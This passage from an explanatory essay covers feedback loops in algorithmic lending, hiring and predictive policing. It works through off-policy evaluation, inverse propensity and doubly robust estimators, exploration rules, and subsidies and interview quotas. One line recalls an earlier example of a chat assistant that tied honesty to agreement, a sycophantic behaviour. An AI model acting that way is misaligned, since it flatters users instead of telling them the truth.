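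A lender can also misjudge the borrowers it approves. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 loans made in 2019 through an American online platform that approves and prices loans automatically. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men.

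The researchers traced these gaps partly to errors in estimating risk. The platform didn't give them its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same variables. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform seems to have made the same errors when it set prices, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

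These errors can't be due only to missing outcomes, because the platform saw how all of these borrowers repaid. The variables that lenders can legally use may not capture all the differences in risk. If they don't, the model is misspecified, like the one that gave all of group B a single repayment rate. Adding race and gender corrected the researchers' model, but American law forbids lenders to use either in such models.

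An audit of approved loans reveals little about who was refused. Coots and colleagues describe a lender that turns away minority applicants at random but offers the rest fair terms, so its returns look the same for every group. An audit would miss lock-in for the same reason. A lender that had stopped lending to most of group B, but still approved a few of its safest members at a fair price, would pass.

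### Do rejections keep the error going?

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary underwriting is a greedy policy, in which the lender retrains its model on its own loans but never makes a loan just to learn from the result.

They simulated this policy alongside two that explore, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling. Thompson sampling randomly draws a set of model parameters from those that are plausible given the data, then ranks applicants as if those parameters were correct. As a result, groups the lender is uncertain about sometimes rank highest. Information-directed sampling weighs the expected cost of a loan against how much the lender would learn from it.

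Each simulated lender had 100 applicants per round and needed 80% of its borrowers to repay, like the lender in the group B example. In some simulations the applicants came from four groups, and the lender could learn nothing about one group from loans to another. The table shows which policies had the lowest regret.

| Applicants and model | Same 100 applicants every round, one loan | New applicants every round, ten loans |
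|---|---|---|
| One group, correct type of model | Both exploring policies beat greedy | Greedy was best |
| Four groups, correct type of model | Both exploring policies beat greedy | Both exploring policies beat greedy |
| Four groups, model too simple | Information-directed sampling was best, Thompson sampling worst | Greedy was best |

When there was one group and a steady supply of new applicants, the greedy lender learned enough from the natural variety among applicants. With four unrelated groups, it settled too early on one that wasn't the best. The theory of greedy learning would predict this. When the model was too simple, none of the policies made a profit, and exploration often made things worse.

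Real lenders probably fall somewhere between these cases, since what they learn about one group usually helps them assess others. The simulated lenders had to make one or ten loans every round, but a real lender can stop lending to everyone it considers a bad risk and so collect even less data. The results are averages over 50 simulations, so they don't show how often a greedy lender gets stuck.

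Kozodoi and colleagues ran a longer simulation, in which a lender approved 15 out of 100 applicants in each of 500 rounds and retrained its model every time. The model slowly improved, but it never caught up with one that learned from the outcomes of all the applicants. On average, the lender's share of bad loans was 6 percentage points higher.

The better model had more data and more representative data, but quantity can't explain the whole gap. That model stopped improving after about 100 rounds, when it had data on about 10,000 outcomes, and the lender had data on about 7,500 by the end. The rest of the gap must come mostly from which applicants' outcomes the lender saw. This supports the claim that rejections can keep an error going, but the evidence comes from a simulation with one lender, applicants who never change and no other source of information.

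To show lock-in at a real lender, researchers would need to find a group the lender had refused for years and lend to randomly chosen members on the usual terms. If the loans were profitable and the lender's next model began to approve the group, the refusals would probably be why the lender's mistaken belief about the group had lasted. Monedo's random loans could provide part of this evidence, but Kozodoi and colleagues used them to compare models and did not track how the company's treatment of a group changed.

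### Could the missing data come from elsewhere?

Real lenders have competitors, credit bureaus and changing staff, any of which might reveal a mistake. Economists have long argued that competition should end unprofitable discrimination, because a company can profit by lending to good applicants whom others refuse. Dobbie and colleagues tentatively checked this by comparing the British company's branches in London, where it faced many competitors, with those in smaller cities. The bias against immigrants was about the same in both. This fits their explanation, since competition doesn't change an examiner's bonus, but it is weaker evidence about how competition affects a false belief.

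Competitors may also lend to the applicants without the lender that refused them learning whether they repay, as in the model of two banks where the cheaper one never sees the repayments. Competitors can even make a lender's own data less favourable. Coots and colleagues point out that safer applicants often turn down an offer for a better one elsewhere. If a lender started lending to a group it had long refused, the safest members might already have loans from someone else, and the rest would repay less often than the group as a whole.

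A credit bureau's repayment records can expose a mistake, as in the earlier example of group B's town dwellers. A bureau's rating is much weaker evidence, because it is itself a prediction. Labelling rejected applicants by their ratings made Monedo's results slightly worse, perhaps because its model already used bureau data and the ratings added little. Bureaus also have the least data on people nobody has lent to. The Nigerian company accepted applicants with no formal financial history, so a bureau may have had no records for some of them.

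New staff can produce new data if they make different decisions. At the British company, 62% of examiners left within six months, and the researchers used the differences between examiners as evidence. The turnover didn't remove the bias, because each new examiner worked for the same kind of bonus. Turnover would be more useful for correcting a false belief, if someone at the company compared the results of strict and lenient examiners.

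Rejected applicants may also get another chance without a change of staff. Björkegren and colleagues mention that credit scores at the Nigerian company changed over time and that people could reapply. The company also routinely ran randomised trials, so it had a way to learn about people it would otherwise refuse.

Automation can remove some of these accidental tests. When a company replaces hundreds of examiners with one model and one cutoff, applicants with the same data get the same decision, and lenient examiners no longer approve people whom strict ones would refuse. Unless the company occasionally changes its model or cutoff, it will learn whether the applicants it would normally refuse would repay only if it deliberately approves some of them.

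## What records can show about actions not taken

A lender that approves a few applicants at random and keeps the right records can use these loans to estimate what it would have earned by approving everyone, or by following some other rule. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another.

### What to record, and when

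*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that chooses news stories for the MSN homepage, among other uses. In a practice called counterfactual logging, the service stores four things for each decision: the context (what the system knew about the case), the action, the reward, and the propensity (the probability with which the policy chose that action). It saves the context, action and propensity when it makes the decision, and adds the reward later.

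Records that engineers piece together afterwards go wrong in several ways. Some systems store only a pointer to a database entry, and another program changes the entry before anyone uses it. A lender doing this might match a decision to an income figure from a year later. In other systems, an editor overrides the algorithm, and the log then pairs the editor's choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. Slow rewards also distort the data. Clickbait gets its clicks quickly, so it looks better than it should in fresh records. To correct for this, MSN waits ten minutes for every reward. A lender would have to wait for the full term of the loan, because borrowers can default early but most take the full term to repay.

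A lender that never recorded propensities can estimate them by modelling who got loans in the past. Kozodoi and colleagues consider past lending records usable for this if the lender has documented every policy change and knows exactly how it approved loans. The estimates can mislead when staff overrule the model for reasons that aren't in the data. Suppose loan officers approved 5% of the rejected applicants from group B, choosing people with a letter from an employer, 95% of whom repay. If nobody recorded the letters, the estimated propensity is 5%, which is right on average. But these loans earn 18.75 each, three times the average if everyone in the group got a loan.

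*Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) shows that estimated propensities can work well if the model of the old policy has the correct form. The records alone can't establish that it does. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) estimates propensities by logistic regression, which never gives a probability of exactly zero. The estimates can therefore make it look as if a lender sometimes approved people whom it always refused.

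### Dividing by the propensity

Suppose the lender's model rejects 1,000 applicants from group B in a month, but the lender gives each of them a 5% chance of a loan anyway. Write r for the profit that a loan to some applicant would bring. Score the applicant r/0.05, or 20r, if they get the loan and 0 if they don't. Averaged over the lottery, the score is

0.05 × 20r + 0.95 × 0 = r.

This holds for every applicant, so the scores add up, on average, to the profit from approving all 1,000. Each approved applicant represents 20 people, and because the approved applicants were chosen purely at random, they don't differ systematically from the others.

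The general version is the inverse propensity estimator. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the new policy takes action a in context x, and pᵢ for the logged propensity in case i. The estimated reward per case is

V = (1/n) × sum over i of [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ] · rᵢ.

An action that the old policy took with probability p appears in the log that fraction of the time. Dividing by p corrects for this, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

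At group B's true repayment rate, the lottery produces about 50 loans that earn 6.25 each on average, or 312.50 in total. Multiplying by 20 gives 6,250, the correct total for 1,000 applicants. But a single loan either earns 25 or loses 100, so profits have a standard deviation of about 45, and the average over 50 loans has a standard error of about 6.3, roughly as large as the average profit per loan. There is a 12% chance that the 50 loans lose money, even though the group is profitable. The lender would need about 400 loans, or eight months of this lottery, to have a four in five chance of an average more than two standard errors above zero.

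The lender can also use the same log to estimate what other policies would earn, such as approving only the town dwellers in group B. Each logged decision is evidence about every policy that might have made the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that the data needed for 21 ordinary A/B tests could be used to evaluate a billion policies.

Survey statisticians worked out this kind of weighting in the 1950s. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied it to advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where an ad appears above the search results only if its score clears a minimum called a reserve. On 22 million results pages over five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers used the logged results to estimate the effect of reserves that Bing had not adopted.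 As a check, Bing ran reserves about 18% lower on a separate set of pages, and the measured ad counts, clicks and revenue closely matched the estimates. The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the random multiplier had covered.

### Crime records that follow the patrols

Police discover crimes where they patrol, so their records partly measure where officers went. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple model of a system that learns from such records. Each day the system sends one officer to one of two neighbourhoods, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents recorded in each. It then adds any incident the officer discovers to the records. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the system eventually sends the officer only to the second.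 If the rates are equal, the split of visits between the two settles at a random level that depends on the starting records.

Suppose the rate is 10% in both neighbourhoods, and the officer spends 90 days out of 100 in neighbourhood A and the other 10 in neighbourhood B. On average the officer finds nine incidents in A and one in B, so A appears to have nine times as much crime. Dividing each count by the probability of a visit corrects for this and gives equal estimates, 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B.

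Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system keeps only 10% of the incidents discovered there and 90% of those discovered in B. If the true rates are a and b, the recorded rates are 0.9 × a × 0.1 = 0.09a and 0.1 × b × 0.9 = 0.09b, which are in the same proportion as a and b.

They tested this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Based on their estimates of the true crime rates, the higher-crime of two neighbourhoods should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected model eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the 56.7% share. The correction also helped PredPol, a commercial prediction system, although its predictions remained noisy. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

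The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop more people per visit in one neighbourhood, dividing by the number of visits does not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed in such ways. Their simulation also chose neighbourhoods by lottery, whereas PredPol normally sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions. If officers never visit an area, the correction has no discovered incidents there to reweight.

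### When the propensity is zero

Suppose the lender now ends its lottery and refuses all 1,000 applicants. Even if it logs every context, action, reward and propensity correctly, the log will contain no loans to group B. The inverse propensity estimate for approving everyone will therefore be zero, even after ten years, whatever the group's true repayment rate.

Evaluation therefore requires positivity, which means that the old policy had some chance of taking each action being evaluated in every relevant case. Logging makes the results of exploration usable, but it can't supply results for actions that were never tried. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the error when positivity fails. The estimator counts the unseen rewards as zero, so it misses the average reward of the actions the old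 policy never took, weighted by how often the new policy would take them. For approving group B, the error is the entire 6.25 per applicant.

D'Amour's microlending company found that a log without exploration can still be used to judge stricter rules, because every loan a stricter rule would approve is already in the log.

An action with a very small propensity is nearly as hard to evaluate from records as one with a propensity of zero. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulate a service with 10,000 items and a new policy that would recommend only the best ten. If the service collects data by picking items uniformly at random, only about one observation in a thousand involves any of those ten. In the simulation, 1,000 observations from a policy that picked among the ten items with the highest estimated rewards gave estimates as accurate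 as those from 100,000 uniform observations.

This saving depends on the estimates being roughly right. A policy that randomises only among its ten highest-rated items gives the other 9,990 a propensity of zero, so its log can't show whether any of them was rated too low. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform randomisation is the safest choice when a firm knows nothing about the rewards or the policies it will later want to evaluate.

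### Adding a model's predictions

The lender could also estimate the value of a new policy by predicting each outcome with a model and averaging the predictions. This direct method has little random error, but it repeats any mistake in the model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two approaches. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with the errors visible in the log:

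V = (1/n) × sum over i of { m(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ] · (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

Here m(xᵢ, π) is the model's predicted reward for the new policy in case i, and m(xᵢ, aᵢ) is its predicted reward for the action the old policy took.

The lender's model expects to lose 12.50 on each loan to group B, so it predicts a loss of 12,500 from approving all 1,000 applicants. With the 5% lottery, the 50 loans do better than predicted by 18.75 each, or 937.50 in total. Multiplying by 20 gives a correction of 18,750, so the final estimate is a profit of 6,250. The correction could make up for a badly wrong prediction because the propensities were right.

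The estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. If both are wrong, the bias is the average of

(1 − ρ) · Δ,

where ρ is the true propensity divided by the recorded one and Δ is the prediction's error. For instance, if the lender recorded 5% when the true chance was 4%, and its predictions were off by 2 per loan, the estimate would be off by only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

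Good predictions also reduce random error, but they can't remove the part that comes from borrowers' luck, which is nearly all of the random error for this lender. Even a correct prediction of 6.25 per loan would reduce the standard error by only about 1%.

Doubly robust estimation does not help when the propensity is zero. With no loans to group B, there are no observed errors to correct, so the estimate stays at the lender's original belief, a loss of 12,500. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, warn that the method then relies on the model's predictions, which are unlikely to be accurate for an action nobody has tried.

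Small propensities cause a different problem because they give a few cases very large weights. Suppose the lender gives 500 applicants who nearly qualified a 10% chance of a loan and the 500 weakest applicants a 1% chance. It makes about five loans to the weakest group, each with a weight of 100. If one of those borrowers defaults instead of repaying, the estimate falls by 12,500, twice the profit at stake.

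Analysts often cap such weights to reduce the estimate's variance, a practice known as clipping. With a maximum weight of 20, the same default lowers the estimate by only 2,500. But the five loans then represent 100 applicants instead of 500, which biases the estimate towards zero for the weakest group.

Bottou and colleagues instead set the largest weights to zero and calculate how much the omitted cases could change the estimate. They report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample. The firm can collect more data in the same way if the main problem is the small sample, but it has to change what it randomises if the main problem is the omitted cases.

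### Lenient examiners and old cutoffs

Firms that never ran a lottery may have records of accidental ones. At the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied, the rotation of loan examiners made approval partly a matter of luck. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, set out the conditions for learning from differences between strict and lenient decision-makers:

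- Cases must reach decision-makers at random, at least among those who could have handled them.
- The decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. If lenient examiners also gave borrowers useful advice, the comparison would credit the loans with the effect of the advice.
- Lenient decision-makers must generally approve the people whom strict ones would approve, plus some others. If a strict examiner approves 60 people, and a lenient one would refuse ten of those and approve 20 others, the difference in profit doesn't measure the value of ten extra loans.

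Measured leniency can also mislead when each examiner handles only a few cases, because it partly reflects the quality of the applicants. If an examiner with ten applicants approves one strong candidate, that approval makes the examiner look ten percentage points more lenient. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues avoid this by leaving out each case when they measure the leniency of the examiner who handled it.

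*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the same reasoning to training prediction models. But comparing lenient and strict examiners can't help with people every examiner would refuse, because their propensity is still zero.

Records from before a policy change give similarly limited evidence. If a lender required an estimated repayment rate of 75% last year and requires 80% now, last year's loans show how applicants between the two cutoffs repaid. Those results apply now only if this year's applicants and economy resemble last year's. The loans also can't show how group B would have repaid, because its estimated rate of 70% was below both cutoffs.

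### Borrowed data and bounds

Natsubori and colleagues propose using logs from similar places, such as other hospitals or countries. Their estimator divides each action's reward into a part that similar places share and a local part, which a model has to predict. A lender that has made no loans to group B could use a sister company's loans to that group. The estimate is unbiased if the model's prediction errors are the same in both places, but the lender can't check this because it has no repayment records of its own for the group.

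For systems that show ranked lists, Tanaka and colleagues use click probabilities in place of propensities. This can work even if a shopping site always shows the same list, because users vary in what they click. The researchers assume that what a user does after clicking on a product doesn't depend on the other products in the list. Every product must also have had some chance of a click, so the method can't evaluate a product that the site never displayed.

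When no such data exist, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst possible results. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines an ordinary estimate for the cases that the log covers with extreme assumptions about the rest. Suppose the lottery covers 90% of group B and loans to these people earn 6.25 on average. A loan to anyone else could earn 25 or lose 100, so the average for the whole group is between −4.38 and 8.13, and the lender can't tell whether approving everyone would be profitable. The lender would need coverage above about 94% to be sure of a profit, as with the credit bureau's figures in the earlier example.

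Records of decisions made by people may support only bounds, not exact estimates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for the case where judges can see things about a defendant that the records omit. It gives exact estimates only if the recorded facts account for who was selected and everyone had some chance of selection.

*DOLCE* (2025) describes another response, which is to evaluate a different policy that the log covers. A lender that approves 5% of some group of applicants by lottery could ask what it would earn by approving 10% of them. This may be useful, but it leaves out the people the lender never approves.

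### When people respond to the new policy

All these methods estimate what would have happened if the firm had made different decisions and people had otherwise behaved as they did. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption. They designed their Bing experiment to fit it. Bing randomised individual page views regardless of the user, so no user saw the new reserves consistently enough to get used to them. If Bing permanently showed more irrelevant ads, users might learn to ignore ads, and advertisers would change their bids.

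The assumption can fail badly in lending. In the earlier example where applicants decide whether to invest in their ability to repay, a lender that announces a 5% approval rate for those who pass its test finds that 8.5% of its borrowers repay. Weighting these loans by 20 produces an estimate that approving everyone who passes would lose a lot of money. That estimate is correct for a lender that secretly approves them all. But if applicants had expected approval, enough of them would have invested to make lending profitable. More loans at the 5% rate would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

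Bottou and colleagues partly relax the assumption by modelling how advertisers would adjust their bids. Their method estimates the effect of a very small change to the system once advertisers have fully responded to it. The method would not find the lender's better outcome, because raising the approval rate slightly from 5% still loses money.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* deals with lenders that repeatedly retrain their models while applicants respond to them. Ordinary retraining on accepted applicants can go wrong even if nobody responds. In the paper's extreme example, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only a tenth of them. After retraining on these loans, the model assigns the other nine tenths the highest default probability it can.

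The proposed remedy uses actual outcomes for accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, it assumes outcomes near the worst in the range that the lender considers possible. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as retraining with everyone's outcomes. But the range must remain correct under each new policy, and only a range of 0% to 100% is certain to. Past loans can narrow the range if the lender knows a limit on how much repayment changes from one policy to the next.

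A lender could directly measure how applicants respond to the new rule by announcing it in randomly chosen towns and recording each town's probability of selection. The lender could then apply the inverse propensity estimator to whole towns, and the estimate would include any change in how residents prepared for a loan. But applicants in the same town would all be responding to the same announcement, so the estimate's precision would depend mainly on the number of towns rather than the number of loans in each.

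## Deliberate exploration, its cost and who pays

To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, a lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on. Computer scientists have developed rules for deciding when such loans are worth making. Economists have studied why firms refuse to make them and whether someone else should cover the losses.

### Rules for exploring

Under the simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best record. With a fixed ε, the learner keeps collecting data indefinitely but also keeps taking actions it expects to be worse. If group B really repaid only 70% of the time, a lender that approved one in fifty of its rejected applicants would lose 0.25 per applicant for as long as it stayed in business. Slivkins shows that if ε shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number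 of rounds so far, regret grows only as t^(2/3).

This rule tests every alternative equally often, even one that has already failed hundreds of times. Upper confidence bounds avoid that waste. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner scores each action by

average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and T is the total number of rounds. It then takes the action with the highest score. The second term is a margin for error, so an action can win because it has done well or because the learner knows little about it.

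This works because the margins are wide enough that the true averages almost certainly lie within them. If the learner picks an inferior action, that action's score is at least as high as the best action's score, which is at least the best action's true average. The inferior action can therefore fall short of the best one by at most twice its own margin. Each try shrinks that margin, so the learner soon abandons a much worse action. For any given set of actions, regret grows with the logarithm of T.

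One of the simulated lenders used Thompson sampling. This method randomly draws values for the average rewards, with values that are more plausible given its data more likely to be drawn, and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data.

Suppose 14 of the lender's first 20 borrowers from group B have repaid. A greedy lender would stop lending to the group. A lender that added two standard errors to its estimate would score the group at about 90% and keep lending. A lender that used Thompson sampling, and began by treating all repayment rates as equally likely, would calculate an 11% chance that the true rate is above 80%, so it would approve about one in nine of the next applicants.

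The textbook margin is much wider than two standard errors because it has to hold in every round and for any distribution of rewards. With 10,000 applicants, it would still be 30 percentage points after 200 loans and take about 1,800 loans to fall to 10 points. A real lender would probably use a narrower margin and accept some risk of getting stuck.

### The price of a trial

A trial of about 200 loans is enough to tell a repayment rate of 85% from the 80% cutoff, because the gap is then two standard errors wide. It would reduce the lender's chance of wrongly dropping group B from 17% to about 2%. If the true rate is 85%, the loans earn an average of 6.25 each, or 1,250 in all. If it is 70%, they lose an average of 12.50 each, or 2,500 in all. The trial is therefore expected to lose money only if the lender was right to refuse the group.

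Whether to run the trial depends on how many applicants will come later. Suppose the lender sees a 10% chance that the rate is 85% and a 90% chance that it is 70%. The trial then loses 2,125 on average. The lender has a 10% chance of earning 6.25 on each later applicant, or 0.625 on average, so it needs about 3,400 later applicants to break even.

A stopping rule makes the trial cheaper. The lender could start with even odds on the two rates, update the odds after every loan, and stop when they reached 50 to 1 in favour of 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the lender would stop after about 60 loans on average and lose about 750. If the true rate were 85%, it would wrongly stop at most 2% of the time. The break-even point would fall to about 1,100 applicants.

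Groups just below the cutoff can cost the most to test. A loan to a group that repays 78% of the time loses only 2.50 on average, but distinguishing that rate from 80% by two standard errors takes about 1,700 loans, which lose about 4,300 in total. Approving everyone regardless of score, as Monedo did for its random sample, is riskier still. Exploration costs a video platform far less than it costs a lender.

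### Why a firm may leave it to others

A lender that sees 100 applicants from group B a year would need 34 years to recover the cost of the 200-loan trial, so a manager who expects to change jobs in three years has little reason to start it.

Competition makes the wait longer. If rivals notice that group B is profitable and take three quarters of the later applicants, the lender needs four times as many applicants to come forward. The rivals may also cut their rates until little profit is left. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) measures the advantage of waiting. A learner working alone has regret that grows at least logarithmically with time, while a free rider who watches that learner can keep its own regret below a fixed amount.

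The free rider doesn't need to see the results. A competent learner ends up taking the best action most of the time, so the free rider can infer the learner's findings from its choices. A bank that sees a competitor open branches in group B's neighbourhoods could learn that group B repays. Free riding is harder when the two firms' customers differ. The paper shows that the free rider may then need to know both the characteristics of the other firm's customers and the outcome for each one.

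### Komiyama and Noda's hiring market

If every firm waits for another to experiment, a whole market can get stuck. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model this in hiring. N firms arrive one after another, and each hires one worker from a pool of candidates. A firm sees each candidate's group and a list of characteristics x, such as exam scores. The candidate's skill is

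y = x·θ + noise,

where θ is an unknown list of weights. Firms estimate θ separately for each group, because the same reference letter or exam score may mean different things for different groups. They share the records of everyone hired so far, starting with an initial sample from each group. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill, because it will not be around to benefit from an experiment.

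The two groups are actually identical, but if the first few minority hires do badly by chance, firms underestimate the minority's θ. They then hire from the majority and learn nothing more about the minority. Komiyama and Noda call it perpetual underestimation when no firm hires from a group again after the initial sample.

The outcome depends on how many candidates each group supplies. If every firm chooses between one majority and one minority candidate, the underestimation corrects itself, and total regret grows no faster than about √N. Sometimes the majority candidate is so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate despite underestimating them, and the new record improves the estimate. Correction takes longer when candidates vary less. If their characteristics average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the relevant chance of a very weak candidate is about 7%. With a standard deviation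 of 1, it is about 0.1%, and the bound on regret is about 50 times higher.

With a larger majority, a weak majority candidate no longer helps, because another one is usually good. Komiyama and Noda prove that regret can then grow in proportion to N, apart from slowly changing logarithmic factors. In their simplest case, with one minority candidate and one characteristic, this requires only slightly more than log₂ N majority candidates, or ten for 1,000 firms. The chance that all ten are below average is 1 in 1,024, so it may never happen in the life of the market. As the number of firms rises from 100 to 10,000, N increases a hundredfold, while √N increases only tenfold.

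### Subsidies that stop when the data suffice

A government could correct this by paying firms to act on upper confidence bounds. For each candidate, it calculates the highest skill plausible given the records and pays the hiring firm the difference between that figure and the ordinary estimate. Firms receive a large subsidy for hiring from a little-known group, and it shrinks as they hire more of its members. Regret then grows only as √N, even with an unbalanced population. But total spending also grows roughly as √N, because some uncertainty always remains and the government must keep paying.

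Komiyama and Noda's hybrid subsidy does end. The government pays the same amount as before, but only while it exceeds

a · σ · |θ̂|,

where σ is the spread of candidates' characteristics, |θ̂| is the size of the estimated weights and a is a number that the government chooses. With a single characteristic, σ · |θ̂| is the spread in estimated skill among the group's candidates. Once the uncertainty is small compared with that spread, strong minority candidates can get hired on their own merits, and firms keep learning without help. Regret still grows as √N, but total spending stays roughly constant however many firms follow. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per job, the hybrid also had slightly lower regret than the permanent subsidy, probably because it didn't keep pushing firms towards minority candidates after they had learned enough.

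There is some evidence that exploration helps in real hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applies confidence bounds to résumé screening, and Komiyama and Noda report that the method improved both the quality and the diversity of the people selected for interview. But the test used old records, which had no interview results for people the firm had turned away, so the researchers had to infer how some of the algorithm's choices would have performed.

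### Interview quotas

A cheaper policy is to require firms to interview someone from each group. The National Football League adopted such a requirement, the Rooney Rule, for hiring head coaches and senior staff, and Amazon and Facebook later introduced similar rules. In Komiyama and Noda's model, a firm can interview two finalists and learn something about each that the application did not show. Without the rule, both finalists may come from the majority every time. With it, an underestimated minority finalist sometimes interviews so well that the firm hires them, and employers in the market learn from the result.

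The rule prevents perpetual underestimation, but it works quickly only if interviews are informative. It also continues to deny interviews to strong candidates, even if firms know everyone's expected skill exactly. When the majority supplies ten candidates and the minority two, the two best candidates will often both come from the majority, and the second-best then loses an interview. Regret therefore grows in proportion to N, as it does without any policy. In the simulations, the permanent rule had higher regret than no rule. Dropping it after the first 100 of 1,000 hires gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

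Interview quotas can also hurt minority candidates. Onuchic cites a different model, from Fershtman and Pavan's *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020), in which this can happen if firms evaluate minority candidates less accurately than others. Firms may well do so when they have little experience with a group.

### A bank with a loss limit

Some banks won't lend even when they expect to make money, because the loans seem too risky. In the two-bank model mentioned earlier, from *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, Bouyamourn and Tolbert trace this to a Value-at-Risk rule. The rule caps the chance of losing more than a set amount, usually at 1% or 5%, and the bank must satisfy it before considering profit.

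For example, suppose a bank expects a profit of 10 per period from group B, and must keep the chance of losing more than 40 below 5%. If profits follow a bell curve, the worst 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The bank can therefore lend only if it thinks the standard deviation is at most

(10 + 40) / 1.645 ≈ 30.

The first bank believes the figure for group B is 40 when it is actually 25, so it refuses to lend to the group and never discovers its mistake. The second bank still lends to group B because its higher interest rates let it tolerate more variation. Bouyamourn and Tolbert call this the subprime trap. It offers one explanation for the finding that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers in America with good credit records were more likely than others to use high-cost lenders.

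A regulator can enable the bank to lend by covering just enough of the risk. At a standard deviation of 40, the 5% worst case is a loss of about 56, so a payment of 16 brings the bank within its limit. A partial guarantee against losses could have the same effect and would cost money only in bad periods. The bank then lends, observes the returns and lowers its estimate of the risk, so the next payment is smaller. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the payments stop after a finite time. The high-cost bank then has to match the lower rate to keep any customers.

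The bank may need support for a long time, even if that time is finite. The updating formula gives the bank's initial estimate the weight of a single observation, so in this example about three periods of typical returns would be enough, at a total cost of about 21. If the initial estimate had the weight of 50 observations, the bank would need support for more than a hundred periods, at a total cost of about 600.

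### When the support can end

Both the guarantee and the hybrid subsidy can end because of assumptions about the group and about how firms learn:

- The group is as good as the policy's designers hope. If the true standard deviation were 35 instead of 25, better data would confirm that the bank should refuse, and the payments would have to continue for as long as the lending did. Komiyama and Noda's guarantee for the hybrid subsidy similarly assumes that the two groups are equally skilled.
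- Firms can express the truth in their models and give new data enough weight. Exploration didn't correct the chat assistant that tied honesty to agreement until honest answers made up more than a quarter of the total.
- People behave the same way with and without the support. If applicants invest in their ability to repay only when they expect approval, loans lose money until the expected approval rate reaches 5/9, and a small subsidised trial would look like a failure.
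- The loans go to a fair sample of the group. Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that borrowers take the cheapest offer. If the high-cost bank cut its rates for its safest customers, the other bank would get the rest and might overestimate the risk again.

A regulator can't confirm the first assumption in advance, because that would require the missing data. It can limit the damage by capping the budget, but if the budget runs out too early, the firms will know no more than they did before.

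### Changing behaviour as well as beliefs

A temporary policy can also work by changing the group's opportunities. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, consider workers who start in an entry-level job and later move to a permanent one. Firms must hire the same share of each group for entry-level jobs, but can hire anyone for permanent ones. The groups are equally able, but a group has a poor reputation when few of its members have recently done well at work, and training then costs its members more.

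Under the rule, firms set a separate training requirement for each group. Equally able people from both groups then enter the market and build a record. The disadvantaged group's reputation improves, training becomes cheaper for its next generation, and the two requirements converge. Eventually firms would hire an equal share of each group even without the rule.

In Coate and Loury's model, quotas could reduce workers' investment in skills because employers sometimes met them by accepting people who failed the test. In Hu and Chen's model, employers can see how much training each worker has and hire only those who meet the requirement for their group, so workers still have an incentive to train. Hu and Chen also argue that no group ends up worse off than under unrestricted hiring if firms want more skilled workers than they can find. This seems to conflict with their assumption that a fixed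 share of all workers get entry-level jobs, since hiring one worker would then mean not hiring another.

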